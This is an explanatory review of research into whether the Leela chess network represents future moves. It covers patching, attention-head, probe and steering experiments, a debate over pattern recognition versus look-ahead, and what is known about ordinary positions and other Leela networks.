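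A simpler reading is that L12H12 links squares where a mate might happen to squares where a promising move might land, whether or not the two belong to the same line. Such a head would seem to follow the line when there is only one, and would produce these crossed links when there are two. The non-mating puzzles count somewhat against this, since the head kept the lines apart there, but Cruz had found that the head behaves differently when mate is possible. Cutting the crossed links and the matching ones separately, in a few dozen positions of this kind, would show whether Leela's choice of move depends on either.

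## Do the representations appear in puzzles Leela gets wrong?

The representations often appear in at least one kind of puzzle that Leela gets wrong. Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle that Leela fails, because they would not have known which continuation to look for. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, noticed that Leela fails some puzzles that its intermediate layers seem to solve. In these puzzles, it is reasonable to look for representations of the correct line. The paper's 2026 revision, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tests these puzzles for look-ahead.

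### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues apply Leela's policy head after every layer, not just the last, to see which move would rank highest if the computation stopped there. This adapts the logit lens, a technique the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020.

The adaptation is needed because of how Leela's layers normalise their vectors. Layer ℓ updates the vector *h* on each square in two steps:

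$$h'_\ell=\text{LayerNorm}\big(\alpha h_{\ell-1}+\text{Attention}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

$$h_\ell=\text{LayerNorm}\big(\alpha h'_\ell+\text{FeedForward}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big)$$

Here α is a constant (about 2.34), and LayerNorm brings the vector to a standard scale and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The policy head was trained on vectors that had gone through all of these steps. To read layer 8, the researchers therefore set the attention and feed-forward outputs of layers 9 to 14 to zero but keep the normalisation. These layers then add no new information to the vectors, which the policy head turns into move probabilities.

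The researchers also drop the constants that the later normalisations would add. Keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and leaves the set of puzzles in the study nearly the same.

Leela doesn't apply its output step to its middle layers during play, so a move that ranks first at layer 8 isn't a decision that Leela made and then reversed. Middle layers may also store information in a different format from the one the output step was trained on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, discusses this limitation for language models. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the network uses. An alternative is to train a separate decoder for each layer, but these decoders learn to reproduce the final output, so they would tend to hide the disagreements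 with it that interest Sandmann and colleagues. The moves produced by the logit lens do get stronger from the early layers to the late ones, which supports using it.

### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one whose correct first move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In the paper's main example, Black can force mate by taking on f1 with the queen. That move leads at every layer from 0 to 13, and then loses to two queen retreats:

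| Move | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (correct) | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The retreats look safe but lose. According to Stockfish, every move except the mating one leaves Black behind by the equivalent of more than four pawns.

Some forgotten puzzles are less dramatic. In one, the correct move, a queen sacrifice, ends with 35.99% and a pawn move with 36.12%, so a tiny change would have made Leela solve it. The word "forgotten" also overstates what usually happens, since the correct move still has a median probability of 16% in the final output across the dataset, down from 26% after layer 13.

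An early lead also doesn't prove that a layer computed the solution. After layer 0 in the main example, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, and the correct move has the largest share. A general tendency to favour captures would produce this, and the first move of the solution is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles. Evidence for look-ahead therefore has to come from other tests.

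For these tests, Sandmann and colleagues built two datasets from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, one of 8,648 forgotten puzzles and one of 23,601 solved ones. Both keep the 2024 conditions on the length of the line, the weak model and the opponent's reply, with the thresholds that Cruz reports. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela misses the first move of the winning line, but it must also give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves have been played.

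### The same tests on solved and forgotten puzzles

On the solved puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues replicated the 2024 findings in the original network, whereas Jenner and colleagues had used a finetuned one. They gave each altered position the history of the unaltered one, so no legal move could lead from the last position in the history to the altered position. They got qualitatively the same results when they repeated the patching with the current position copied into every history slot, and again with the finetuned network.

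The forgotten puzzles show the same pattern with smaller effects. Patching the target squares of the first and third moves lowers the log odds of the correct move far more than patching other squares does. (The line for the third move also includes the targets of any later moves, and counts whichever has the largest effect.)

The smaller effects may reflect how the altered positions were chosen rather than weaker look-ahead. Under the 2024 rule, an altered position must reduce the correct move's probability to below 10%. In forgotten puzzles that move may start at 6%, already below the threshold, so the researchers instead require its log odds to fall by at least 1.0. In a solved puzzle where the correct move starts at the median of about 80%, the log odds must fall by more than 3.5 under the 2024 rule. Patching one square usually reproduces only part of the difference between the two positions,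 and in forgotten puzzles there is a smaller difference to reproduce.

The link from the third move's square to the first's, through attention head L12H12, also matters. Cutting it lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, and in 61.6% of cases has a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. In the queen puzzle, it reduces the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the final output uses the look-ahead information even in these puzzles, though not enough to rank the correct move first. Sandmann and colleagues' claim that the model computes the solution "but does not use it" is therefore too strong. Cutting the corresponding links in L12H17 and L13H3, two of the heads that Cruz identified, has similar effects, while cutting those in L11H10 and L11H13 has no visible effect.

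Probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. Because Leela chooses the wrong first move in the forgotten puzzles, the researchers give the probe the correct one, and it only has to find the follow-up to a move that Leela rejects. Part of the gap may be unrelated to Leela's representations. Probes on a randomly initialised network also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, which suggests that the third moves in those puzzles are harder to guess. And if the researchers trained a separate probe on 70% of each dataset, as their description suggests, the forgotten set provided only about 6,050 training puzzles, compared with 16,500 in the solved set. A more interesting test would be to apply the probe trained on solved puzzles to the forgotten ones, to see whether Leela stores the third move in the same way in both.

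### How often look-ahead is present

Averages don't show how many forgotten puzzles involve look-ahead, so Sandmann and colleagues applied their presence criterion to each one. The criterion requires that patching the third move's target square lower the log odds further than 95% of patches to random squares do.

By this criterion, look-ahead is present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that could be used for patching. The figure would be about 5% if the third move's square were no different from a random one. The other forgotten puzzles were left out because they had no suitable altered position or their important squares overlapped.

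The criterion is fairly lenient, though. Most squares have little to do with the tactic, so an effect can be larger than 95% of random ones and still be small. The third move's square may also matter for reasons other than a future move, such as being next to the enemy king. A stricter control would use squares that are just as involved in the tactic, such as others that the same piece attacks. The 85.9% is better read as the share of puzzles where the third move's square clearly matters than as the share where Leela has worked out the line.

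### How often the correct move depends on it

Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether look-ahead causes the correct move to lead at layer 13. They took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead is present and the correct move still leads at that layer, cut links in the attention heads, and read layer 13 again.

| Links cut | Correct move loses first place | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
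| Third move to first in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Strongest other link in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Third move to first in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Strongest other link in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The control cuts change the top move surprisingly often because the correct move tends to lead only narrowly at this layer, with a median probability of 39%. The right-hand column avoids this problem and shows a much clearer difference between the look-ahead links and the controls.

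Sandmann and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds, since information about the third move can also reach the first move's square by other routes. That is reasonable, but the correct move survives both cuts in 55.6% of these puzzles, and the test can't show whether this is due to those other routes or to a simple preference for a forcing capture.

It also covers less than half of the forgotten puzzles, because the correct move leads at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648. In the others, the correct move has already lost first place by then. If it led only before layer 12, L12H12 can't have caused the loss, because that head had not yet run. Across all 3,781, without applying the presence criterion, cutting both links removes the correct move from first place in 32.2%. That is about 1,200 puzzles, or one in seven of all forgotten puzzles, and it is the most direct evidence that Leela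 can look ahead, arrive at the right move and then output another.

### A late preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues propose that Leela's last layers favour safe moves over the tactical solution. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

To measure such preferences, they used the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that scores features such as king safety and threats by handwritten rules. Write *c*(*s*) for the score of one feature in position *s*, and *s*<sub>m</sub> for the position after move *m*. If the readout at layer ℓ gives that move the probability π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*), the layer's preference for the feature is

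$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m)-c(s)\big)$$

Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8.

On average over 10,000 positions from games between engines, the readouts in the early and middle layers put more weight on moves that create threats or expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, the weight shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

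To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers changed it by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's activations. For each feature, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most shift the final output toward that feature. They then added or subtracted that direction on all 64 squares and counted how many puzzles Leela solved.

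On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. It raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set. Random directions helped far less. The intervention is large because the added vector is half as long as the average vector at that layer, but the setting was not tuned on the forgotten puzzles.

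Leela's training objective does not seem to cause these errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates training targets on each forgotten puzzle, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and a preference for safety would usually have been sensible in the ordinary positions that did.

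### What the explanation leaves open

Steering may work simply by making Leela more aggressive. Puzzles usually reward aggressive moves, so a more aggressive Leela should solve more of them, whether or not it had found the solution before. In the general set, the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the correct move had never ranked first at any layer.

Sandmann and colleagues addressed part of this concern by measuring how well each of 31 features distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the alternatives. This measure correlated moderately (0.45) with how well steering with the feature recovered forgotten puzzles. But the features for the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the enemy king's vulnerability all worked better than this correlation predicts. So the steering does more than promote captures and checks, though it might still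 promote aggressive moves whether or not they work.

The altered positions from the patching experiment could settle this. They look almost the same as the puzzles, but the puzzle's correct move works less well in them. If steering lets a solution Leela has already found reach the output, the steered network should still choose another move in many of these positions. If steering only makes Leela more likely to sacrifice, it should often play the move there too. Researchers could also cut the look-ahead links while steering and count how many of the recovered puzzles Leela fails again.

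Steering at layer 2 provides some evidence for a late override. Steering towards exposing the enemy king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. The correct move's probability hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. The early intervention apparently worked by weakening whatever normally lowers the move's probability at the end.

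Sandmann and colleagues do not identify the components that implement the preference for safety, and the preference does not explain why Leela forgets some sacrifices and plays others. At layer 13, the correct move already ranks first in 76.7% of the solved puzzles, so the last layer moves it into first place in the remaining 5,500 or so. In the forgotten set, the last layer moves the correct move out of first place in about 3,800 puzzles. If the last layer mainly suppressed risky moves, it should not correct more of these puzzles than it spoils. Some of the apparent override also comes from the definition of a forgotten puzzle, which is one where the final output is worse than an earlier readout.

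### Which filter the study relaxes

The study keeps the 2024 conditions, except that Leela no longer has to get the first move right. It also requires the correct first move to rank first at some earlier layer, so it covers only puzzles where Leela found the move and then "forgot" it. This excludes many failures. The recovery rates for the general set of 10,000 puzzles imply that Leela forgot the correct move in about 450, while in about 700 that move never ranked first at any layer. Leela might represent the winning line in some of those 700 too, but the look-ahead tests did not cover that kind of failure.

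The lines are still forcing, the weak model still misses the first move, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. The results therefore extend the 2024 findings to failures in the same kind of position, but not to quiet positions or positions where the opponent has a real choice.

Among positions of that kind, requiring Leela to solve the puzzle excluded many puzzles that contain look-ahead. By the presence criterion, about 4,800 forgotten puzzles contain look-ahead, which is more than a fifth of the size of the 2024 dataset.

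## Could recognition of multi-move patterns explain the results?

Recognition of multi-move patterns could explain most of the results. A network that had memorised tactical patterns several moves long would also need information about the squares of future moves. The experiments show that Leela uses such information but reveal much less about how Leela arrives at it.

The reader who proposed a heuristic for the knight puzzle also raised the objection, under the announcement post, that Leela might be recognizing multi-move patterns. In September 2024 the same reader tested Leela on composed chess problems. The test has serious weaknesses, and later data on Leela's win estimates change what the test results mean, but nobody has fully answered the objection.

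### A pattern with exceptions

In the comments under Jenner and colleagues' post, this critic described how training could refine the heuristic that favours knight to g6. At first the network would sometimes play the sacrifice when it doesn't work. Over many games it would learn exceptions, such as when Black has a bishop on d2, which can move to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2, which guards h4.

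Replacing the h4 vector would disrupt the finished pattern as well as look-ahead, so the critic concluded that these methods can't distinguish the two even in principle.

The difference should appear in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game had included a bishop dropping back to block this mate. A network that relied on the pattern would still play knight to g6, even if it had general circuits for how bishops move, because it had not learned this exception. A network with a general look-ahead procedure would follow the line to the rook's check, find the bishop's reply and reject the sacrifice.

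Jenner replied that there is a continuum between the two. A network might learn the knight sacrifice only for these exact squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It might learn that the pawn on h7 can't really protect g6, because capturing opens the file, and apply this to pieces other than knights. It might learn about the blocking bishop only for a rook on h4, for any rook mate on the h-file, or for rook mates in general. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads as evidence of mechanisms that many positions share.

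That evidence counts against the crudest version of the objection, in which Leela stores a separate pattern for each arrangement of squares. L12H12 links the third move's target to the first's wherever they are on the board, and Cruz found that it responds to recurring patterns of target squares. But the critic also allows for patterns built from general circuits, and L12H12 could be one of those circuits. It might pass on the information that a rook can safely reach h4, while a learned pattern determines how Leela uses that information.

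Each corrupted position used for patching contains a small change that makes Leela reject the winning move, so Leela responds to a great many exceptions, whether it has memorised them or works them out. However, Jenner and colleagues kept only changes that Leela responded to, so these positions don't show how many exceptions it misses.

Researchers could use Stockfish to find every small change to a position that refutes the winning line, then count how often Leela still plays the move. If Leela relies on memorised exceptions, it should make more mistakes when the refutation rarely occurs in its training games. This should be feasible, since Jenner and colleagues note that the training data has an open licence.

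### A thought experiment about checkmate

The critic also proposed a more direct test, which would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The test would remove one tactical pattern from the mate-prediction data but leave it in the move data, so the network would learn to play the right moves without learning that they lead to mate. If the network looks ahead, it should be able to follow its own moves to the final position and find the mate anyway. The critic expected it to fail almost completely at predicting these mates.

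Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrow pattern and was less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. Jenner also thought success was more likely if the two predictions shared most of the network's computation.

If both predictions use the same layers, the test is less decisive than it seems, because a pattern detector in those layers could help with both. For example, the detector might respond to any strong attack on the king, and the network could have learned from other examples to predict mate from such attacks because they often succeed. The network would then pass the test without looking ahead.

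Nobody has reported running this experiment, but comparing the outputs of Leela's policy and value heads allows a similar test. The critic reasoned that if the policy head favors the first move of a mating line because Leela has found the mate, the value head should also rate a win as nearly certain. If Leela has only matched a pattern, the policy head might favor the right move while the value head gives a modest chance of winning.

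### The composed problems

The critic collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. People invent these positions rather than taking them from games, and usually design the solutions to be hard to guess. The positions should therefore be less familiar to Leela than those from games.

Many of the problems used invented rules. After removing these and checking the solutions with Stockfish, the critic had 54,424 problems, all with White to move and win. In many of them, White is so far ahead that almost any sensible move wins, and the challenge is finding the fastest mate, which Leela wasn't trained to do. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. In 1,274 of these, White could force mate in fewer than ten moves.

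Leela ranked the correct first move highest in slightly more than half of the 1,895. With perhaps 30 or 40 legal moves in a typical position, that is far better than chance. But three other results seemed to the critic to count against look-ahead:

- Leela solved long mates more often than short ones. People and search-based engines find long mates harder, because there are more possible lines to check.
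- Its average win estimate was about 40% on the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% on those it missed. There was no jump in confidence when it found the right move.
- The estimate depended heavily on material. When White was far enough behind, the average estimate fell to about zero, even in problems that were winning and that Leela had solved.

The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at solving puzzles or predicting results. But the critic conceded that the findings would fit if Leela relied mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helped.

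The result about length is weak evidence for this conclusion. The critic suggested that short mates have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves with which to make the problem interesting. If so, length and surprise affect difficulty in opposite directions, and the averages can't separate the two effects. Researchers would have to compare short and long mates whose first moves are equally surprising, measured for instance by the probability the weak model assigns to the move.

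Limited look-ahead would also produce little difference between most of these lengths. The papers count both sides' moves, so a mate in four by White takes seven moves and a mate in eight takes fifteen. The effects in Lichess puzzles are already small by the seventh move. If Leela's look-ahead ends around there, it doesn't reach the end of a mate in five or a mate in eight, so there is no reason to expect one to be harder for Leela than the other.

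Composed problems differ from the filtered puzzles in more than familiarity. Composers usually avoid starting with a check or capture, and they often give Black several defences that each need a different answer. The filtered puzzles have predictable replies, and in most of them the opponent captures the piece that made the first move. Leela could look ahead along a single forced line and still do badly when it has to work out several lines. A fairer test of the effect of unfamiliarity would compare composed problems with Lichess puzzles that have lines of the same length and the same number of reasonable replies.

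### Luck and the weak model

Jenner replied that many of these problems are probably too hard for Leela, which gets the first move right partly by luck. The move may look natural for reasons unrelated to why it wins, so Leela can rank it first without having found the winning line. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by using a weak model to filter out puzzles with easily guessed moves.

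The critic had considered filtering the composed problems in the same way, but expected people to call the filtering adversarial. The filter would pick out problems that neural networks are bad at, and the test would then show that a larger network is bad at them too.

This would be a fair complaint about the share of problems that Leela solves, but not about its win estimates. Researchers could keep only the problems that Leela solves and the weak model fails, as in the 2024 dataset, and then check Leela's win estimates. Selecting problems that Leela solves can't bias the test against it. If the estimates stayed near 40% even on these problems, Jenner's explanation would be much less convincing.

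By the end of the exchange, Jenner and the critic disagreed more about what to call Leela's behaviour than about Leela itself. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic had deliberately written about *search*, meaning going through possible outcomes, while Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead.

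Jenner objected to "ruling out" a larger role for calculation on the basis of such specific puzzles. That objection is right, because a test on problems that Leela mostly can't solve gives little information about how it solves the others.

The critic also suggested finetuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should transfer well to helpmates, while patterns for beating an opponent should be nearly useless. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition than search. The critic agreed that the result would probably be hard to interpret.

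### What the win estimate measures

The argument from win estimates assumes that a network that has found a forced mate should be close to certain of winning. The 2026 paper by Sandmann and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. They measured the value head's output on their solved and forgotten Lichess puzzles:

| Average win estimate | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| In the puzzle position | 63.0% | 21.6% |
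| Average over the moves Leela might play | 70.4% | 23.0% |
| After the correct first move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

The middle row comes from the Bellman equation, a standard result in reinforcement learning. A position's value depends on what the player does next, so it should equal the average value of the positions that the player's moves lead to, weighted by how likely each move is. If π(*m*) is the policy's probability for move *m*, and *V*(*s*<sub>m</sub>) is the player's win estimate after that move, then

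$$\hat V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

In forgotten puzzles, the correct move has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to a win estimate of about 76%, so it contributes 12.8 of the total 23.0 percentage points. Most of the rest comes from moves that lead to roughly equal positions, where Leela still estimates some chance of winning.

Leela's training doesn't directly force the value head to match this average. But the two heads share all 15 layers and learn from the same games, so it makes sense that they roughly agree. The direct estimate gives a draw a probability 6 to 8 percentage points higher than the average does.

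This changes the meaning of the critic's 40% and 30%. Suppose Leela gives a mating move a probability of 45%, every other move loses, and the value head gives a 100% chance of winning once the mating move has been played. The win estimate should then be about 45%, even though Leela ranks the right move first and evaluates the resulting position perfectly. In another problem, Leela might give the mating move 30% and a losing move 50%, and so fail with a win estimate of about 30%. The critic counted a problem as solved whenever the right move ranked first, whatever its probability. The missing jump in confidence may only mean that Leela often ranked the right move first by a narrow margin.

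The gap between solved and forgotten Lichess puzzles is much larger, 63.0% against 21.6%, but it doesn't prove the opposite, because the selection conditions alone would produce a large gap if Leela's win estimate follows its policy. A puzzle entered the solved set only if Leela gave the correct move a probability of at least 50%, and the forgotten set only if Leela ranked another move first.

The Bellman equation doesn't fully explain the low estimates, though. The value head learns from games in which a search, not the policy alone, chooses the moves. On the forgotten puzzles, this search would give the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. If Leela's estimates after that move are about right, the win estimate before it should be around 70% instead of 21.6%. So the low estimate is a mistake, and the policy makes the same mistake when it gives the correct move too little probability.

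A low win estimate is therefore still evidence that Leela hasn't solved a problem, but it adds little to what the policy's uncertainty already shows. To get more from the composed problems, one would have to compare the move probability and the win estimate for each problem. If Leela gave the right move a 90% probability but estimated only a 40% chance of winning, the critic's explanation would be a good one. If it gave the move a probability of about 40%, the two outputs would match.

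### Three puzzles where the two outputs disagree

The agreement in Sandmann and colleagues' data is between averages, and it can hide large differences in individual puzzles. They report enough figures for three forgotten puzzles to calculate the weighted average for each:

| Correct move | Probability | Win estimate after the move | Weighted average | Direct win estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes c8 | 28.7% | 100.0% | about 29% | 12.3% |
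| Queen takes b1 | 36.0% | 99.3% | about 36% | 8.3% |
| Rook takes g4 | 12.1% | 97.9% | about 12% | 4.5% |

In all three puzzles, the direct estimate is less than half of what the policy's probabilities imply. In the second, Leela's policy gives a queen sacrifice a 36% chance of being played. Its evaluation after the sacrifice is an almost certain win, but its evaluation beforehand is only an 8.3% chance of winning. This is close to what the critic described, where the policy favours a winning move but the evaluation doesn't reflect the win. Three selected examples can't show how common this is, and since the averages nearly match, the direct estimate must be higher than the implied one in other puzzles.

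Even here, the result could have an explanation other than pattern recognition. The policy head scores a move from the vectors on two squares, while the value head compresses and combines the vectors on all 64. Information about a future move might therefore reach the square where the policy head uses it but have less influence on the overall evaluation.

These examples also bear on the critic's result about material. After queen takes b1, Leela's win estimate rises to 99.3%, even though the opponent is about to capture the queen. So Leela can recognise a win despite the coming loss of a queen when the mate is close enough. In the composed problems where White was far behind, the estimate might also have risen after the right first move. If it stayed near zero, Leela didn't recognise the win even after that move, which would be good evidence that it chose the move by luck or from a shallow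 pattern.

In 97.0% of all forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela prefers. A perfect look-ahead procedure would have made this comparison in the original position. If Leela does look ahead, it misses much of what the value head detects once the move has been played.

### Interventions on the win estimate

Jenner and colleagues added value-head experiments to the NeurIPS version of their paper. These show that, in the filtered puzzles, Leela's evaluation also depends on information about the continuation. It is therefore hard to argue that Leela uses this information only to guess a promising move. But a memorised pattern could raise both the move's probability and the win estimate, so the result is consistent with both look-ahead and pattern recognition.

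Jenner described a more suggestive experiment to Filan. In a few positions with two moves that could start a mating sequence, the team intervened on one move, and Leela's win estimate stayed high. When they intervened on both, the estimate fell by more than the sum of the separate effects. Jenner took this as a sign that the evaluation works like a logical "or", in which either route is enough to win.

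Two patterns that each signal a win would naturally behave this way, but a single pattern for the whole position would not. The Bellman equation also predicts this result, because the policy can shift its probability to one route when the other is blocked. The team never published the experiment because many suitable puzzles were hard to find automatically.

### Which claims survive

The objection does not undermine the measurements. In the filtered puzzles, the third move's square affects Leela's choice, and a probe can usually identify that square. The critic's explanation predicts the first result and is compatible with the second. It also makes little difference to which positions reveal information about future moves, because the experiments detect that information in those positions however Leela produces it.

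Jenner and colleagues' claim of look-ahead still holds under their broad definition, which is that Leela represents particular later moves and uses them to choose the current one. A sufficiently detailed pattern could meet this definition. If Leela stores "rook to h4 gives mate here" and plays the knight move because of it, then it is using a future move, even if it learned the connection from thousands of similar positions. A pattern that only checks whether certain squares are free, without representing the rook's move, would not meet the definition. The experiment on piece-movement heads is the best evidence against this simpler kind of pattern, because the effect depended on which piece would make the third move.

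The results do not show that Leela has a general procedure that would work on combinations unlike any in its training. Jenner conceded to Filan that it is hard to rule out alternative explanations for the intervention results, and neither the puzzles nor the composed problems separate unfamiliar positions from difficult ones. Jenner and colleagues called their findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead" in the June 2024 version of their paper and "clear evidence" in the NeurIPS version. The second phrase is easier to defend, since an existence proof would have to rule out the alternatives.

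The critic's broader conclusion that calculation contributes little to Leela's success on puzzles doesn't follow from the composed problems either. Those problems make it unlikely that Leela reliably calculates long mates with many variations in a single pass, but Jenner and colleagues never claimed that it does.

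## What is known about ordinary positions and other Leela networks?

Very little is known about either. The patching, attention and probe experiments described so far all used tactical puzzles and the same network, T82-768x15x24h (T82). Three searches of preprints from 2025 onwards and two general web searches found no study that patches or probes Leela for future moves in quiet or unfiltered positions. None of these searches was specific to openings or endgames, so they could have missed a study limited to those.

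Jenner and colleagues write that they are "*not* claiming that Leela uses look-ahead in *every* state". They point out that even people can judge many positions by heuristics when there are no complicated tactics. They think measuring the role of look-ahead across all positions would require a better understanding of how Leela combines it with heuristics. The only direct report on random positions is Jenner's anecdotal remark that the mechanisms are much less common in them.

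### What researchers have measured in ordinary positions

Researchers have examined networks like Leela on ordinary positions at least three times, but for other purposes.

Sandmann and colleagues took 10,000 positions from games between engines and compared each layer's ranking of the legal moves with the final ranking. The correlation is negative in the early layers, stays low until about layer 12 and then rises sharply. So Leela's preferences change late in ordinary positions as well as in puzzles. But in a small share of positions, the early layers already give nearly the final probabilities. Attention head L12H12 probably has little influence on the choice of move in these positions, because it comes later, in layer 12.

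Lin and colleagues studied the larger network BT4 on random positions from real games. For each of the two moves BT4 rated highest, they listed the 100 internal features that most affected that move's probability. The two lists overlapped by 7% on average. They also measured where on the board the influential features were in 1,000 random positions. The share on the chosen move's source and target squares rises with depth and is close to 100% by the last layer, as the policy head requires. Nobody has checked whether the third move's target square is unusually common among the other influential squares in earlier layers, which would be a simple first test of look-ahead in ordinary play.

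The third study, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), describes a family of chess transformers with a design close to T82's. One, Leela-CF, plays for the Leela engine, and another, MAIA-3, predicts human moves. The study compares MAIA-3's attention patterns across 30,000 positions from online blitz games, but the comparison does not involve future moves. It also shows a head in Leela-CF that covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves later. If T82's heads change in the same way, a head that carries information about the third move in middlegame puzzles may do something else in an endgame.

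### Why the puzzle methods work badly here

A puzzle has one correct first move, a predictable reply and one correct follow-up. In a quiet opening position, White may want to develop a bishop, castle and bring a rook to the centre, and several orders may be equally good. The position then has no single correct third move, which limits how accurately a probe can predict the one that will be played.

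Patching has a similar problem. Suppose three first moves each have a probability of 30% and prepare the same rook move, and that replacing the vector on the rook's future square lowers each first move's score by 1. Because the three scores fall together, each move still has a probability of about 26%, and its log odds drop by only 0.22. If only one of the moves had depended on the rook move, its log odds would have dropped by 1. Patching could therefore show almost no effect in a position where the follow-up matters to every good move. Cruz also attributed the smaller effects with two candidate moves mostly to divided probability.

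Altered versions of ordinary positions are also harder to make. When the best move is a sacrifice that depends on a later checkmate, it is easy to find a small change that ruins it. A developing move usually has several advantages, so it may still be good after a change removes one of them.

Kings and pawns make many of the important moves in endgames, but Jenner and colleagues identified piece-movement heads only for knights, bishops and rooks. Their experiment on those heads can't be repeated on a king march until someone finds the heads for king moves.

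Finding no effect in quiet positions could mean that Leela doesn't represent future moves there, or that the measurement is poor. A positive result could also mislead. In quiet positions, the player can often make the planned third move immediately, so its target square may matter only because Leela is evaluating it as the current move. In openings, a probe could also learn common move sequences.

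### Playing strength by layer

The best indirect evidence from unfiltered play comes from a tournament that Sandmann and colleagues held between versions of T82 that stop at different layers. Their layer-by-layer readout converts the vectors after each version's last layer into a move. Every pair of versions played from 200 standard openings, once with each colour, so the games included whatever quiet positions and endgames arose. The versions always chose the top-ranked move in this tournament, and sampled moves according to their probabilities in a second one.

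| Move read after | Elo, top move played | Elo, moves drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 993 | 810 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 872 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 876 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1065 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1119 |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 2268 | 1367 |

Strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 11, then rises by 1,151 points over the last three layers. The same versions showed a similar late rise when they played on Lichess. Layers 12 and 13 contain the heads that pass information from the third move's square to the first move's square in puzzles. This overlap suggests, but does not prove, that Leela becomes strong when look-ahead information reaches the first move.

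The timing fits that explanation, but any other part of these layers could also be responsible for the improvement. For example, the late preference for safe moves, which makes the network fail some puzzles, probably prevents many blunders in ordinary games, and avoiding blunders raises a player's rating a lot.

The largest gain also comes from a layer where researchers have found no head that carries information about the third move. That layer, layer 14, is the last one and adds 598 points, more than half of the total. Layer 12, which contains L12H12, adds 239, enough to score about 80% against the version that stops one layer earlier. Layer 14 might still make better use of look-ahead information from earlier layers. But its feed-forward network makes an unusually large change to the vectors in ordinary positions, which could improve play in many ways unrelated to future moves.

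Some of the rise may come from the readout. If the policy head decodes the earlier layers' vectors poorly, the versions that stop at those layers play worse than the information in those vectors would allow.

A better test would be to replace the outputs of L12H12, L12H17 and L13H3 with their average values, have the modified network play a few thousand games, and compare its rating with those of versions in which three other heads from the same layers are replaced instead. A much larger rating loss from replacing the original three would show that they matter in ordinary play. It wouldn't prove that they matter because of look-ahead, since they may have other functions in quiet positions.

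### Other Leela networks

Sandmann and colleagues also applied their layer-by-layer readout to four Leela networks other than T82, with 10 or 15 layers and vectors of 256 to 768 numbers. As in T82, later layers of each network failed some puzzles that earlier layers had solved. This result doesn't show whether the other networks look ahead, because the researchers measured only which puzzles each layer solved, and a network that used only heuristics could also change its top-ranked move in late layers.

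| Network | What researchers measured | Evidence of future moves |
|---|---|---|
| T82 | Patching, attention links and probes | Yes, in selected puzzles |
| Four other Leela networks | Puzzles solved at each layer | Not tested |
| BT4 | Features that affect candidate moves | One reported example |
| Leela-CF | Playing strength and some attention patterns | No test found |

The example from BT4 is the closest thing to a replication on a newer network. Lin and colleagues report that, in one position, their method recovers the look-ahead described by Jenner and colleagues, along with a more complete chain of computation. This makes it less likely that look-ahead is peculiar to T82, but one example isn't enough to tell how common it is in BT4.

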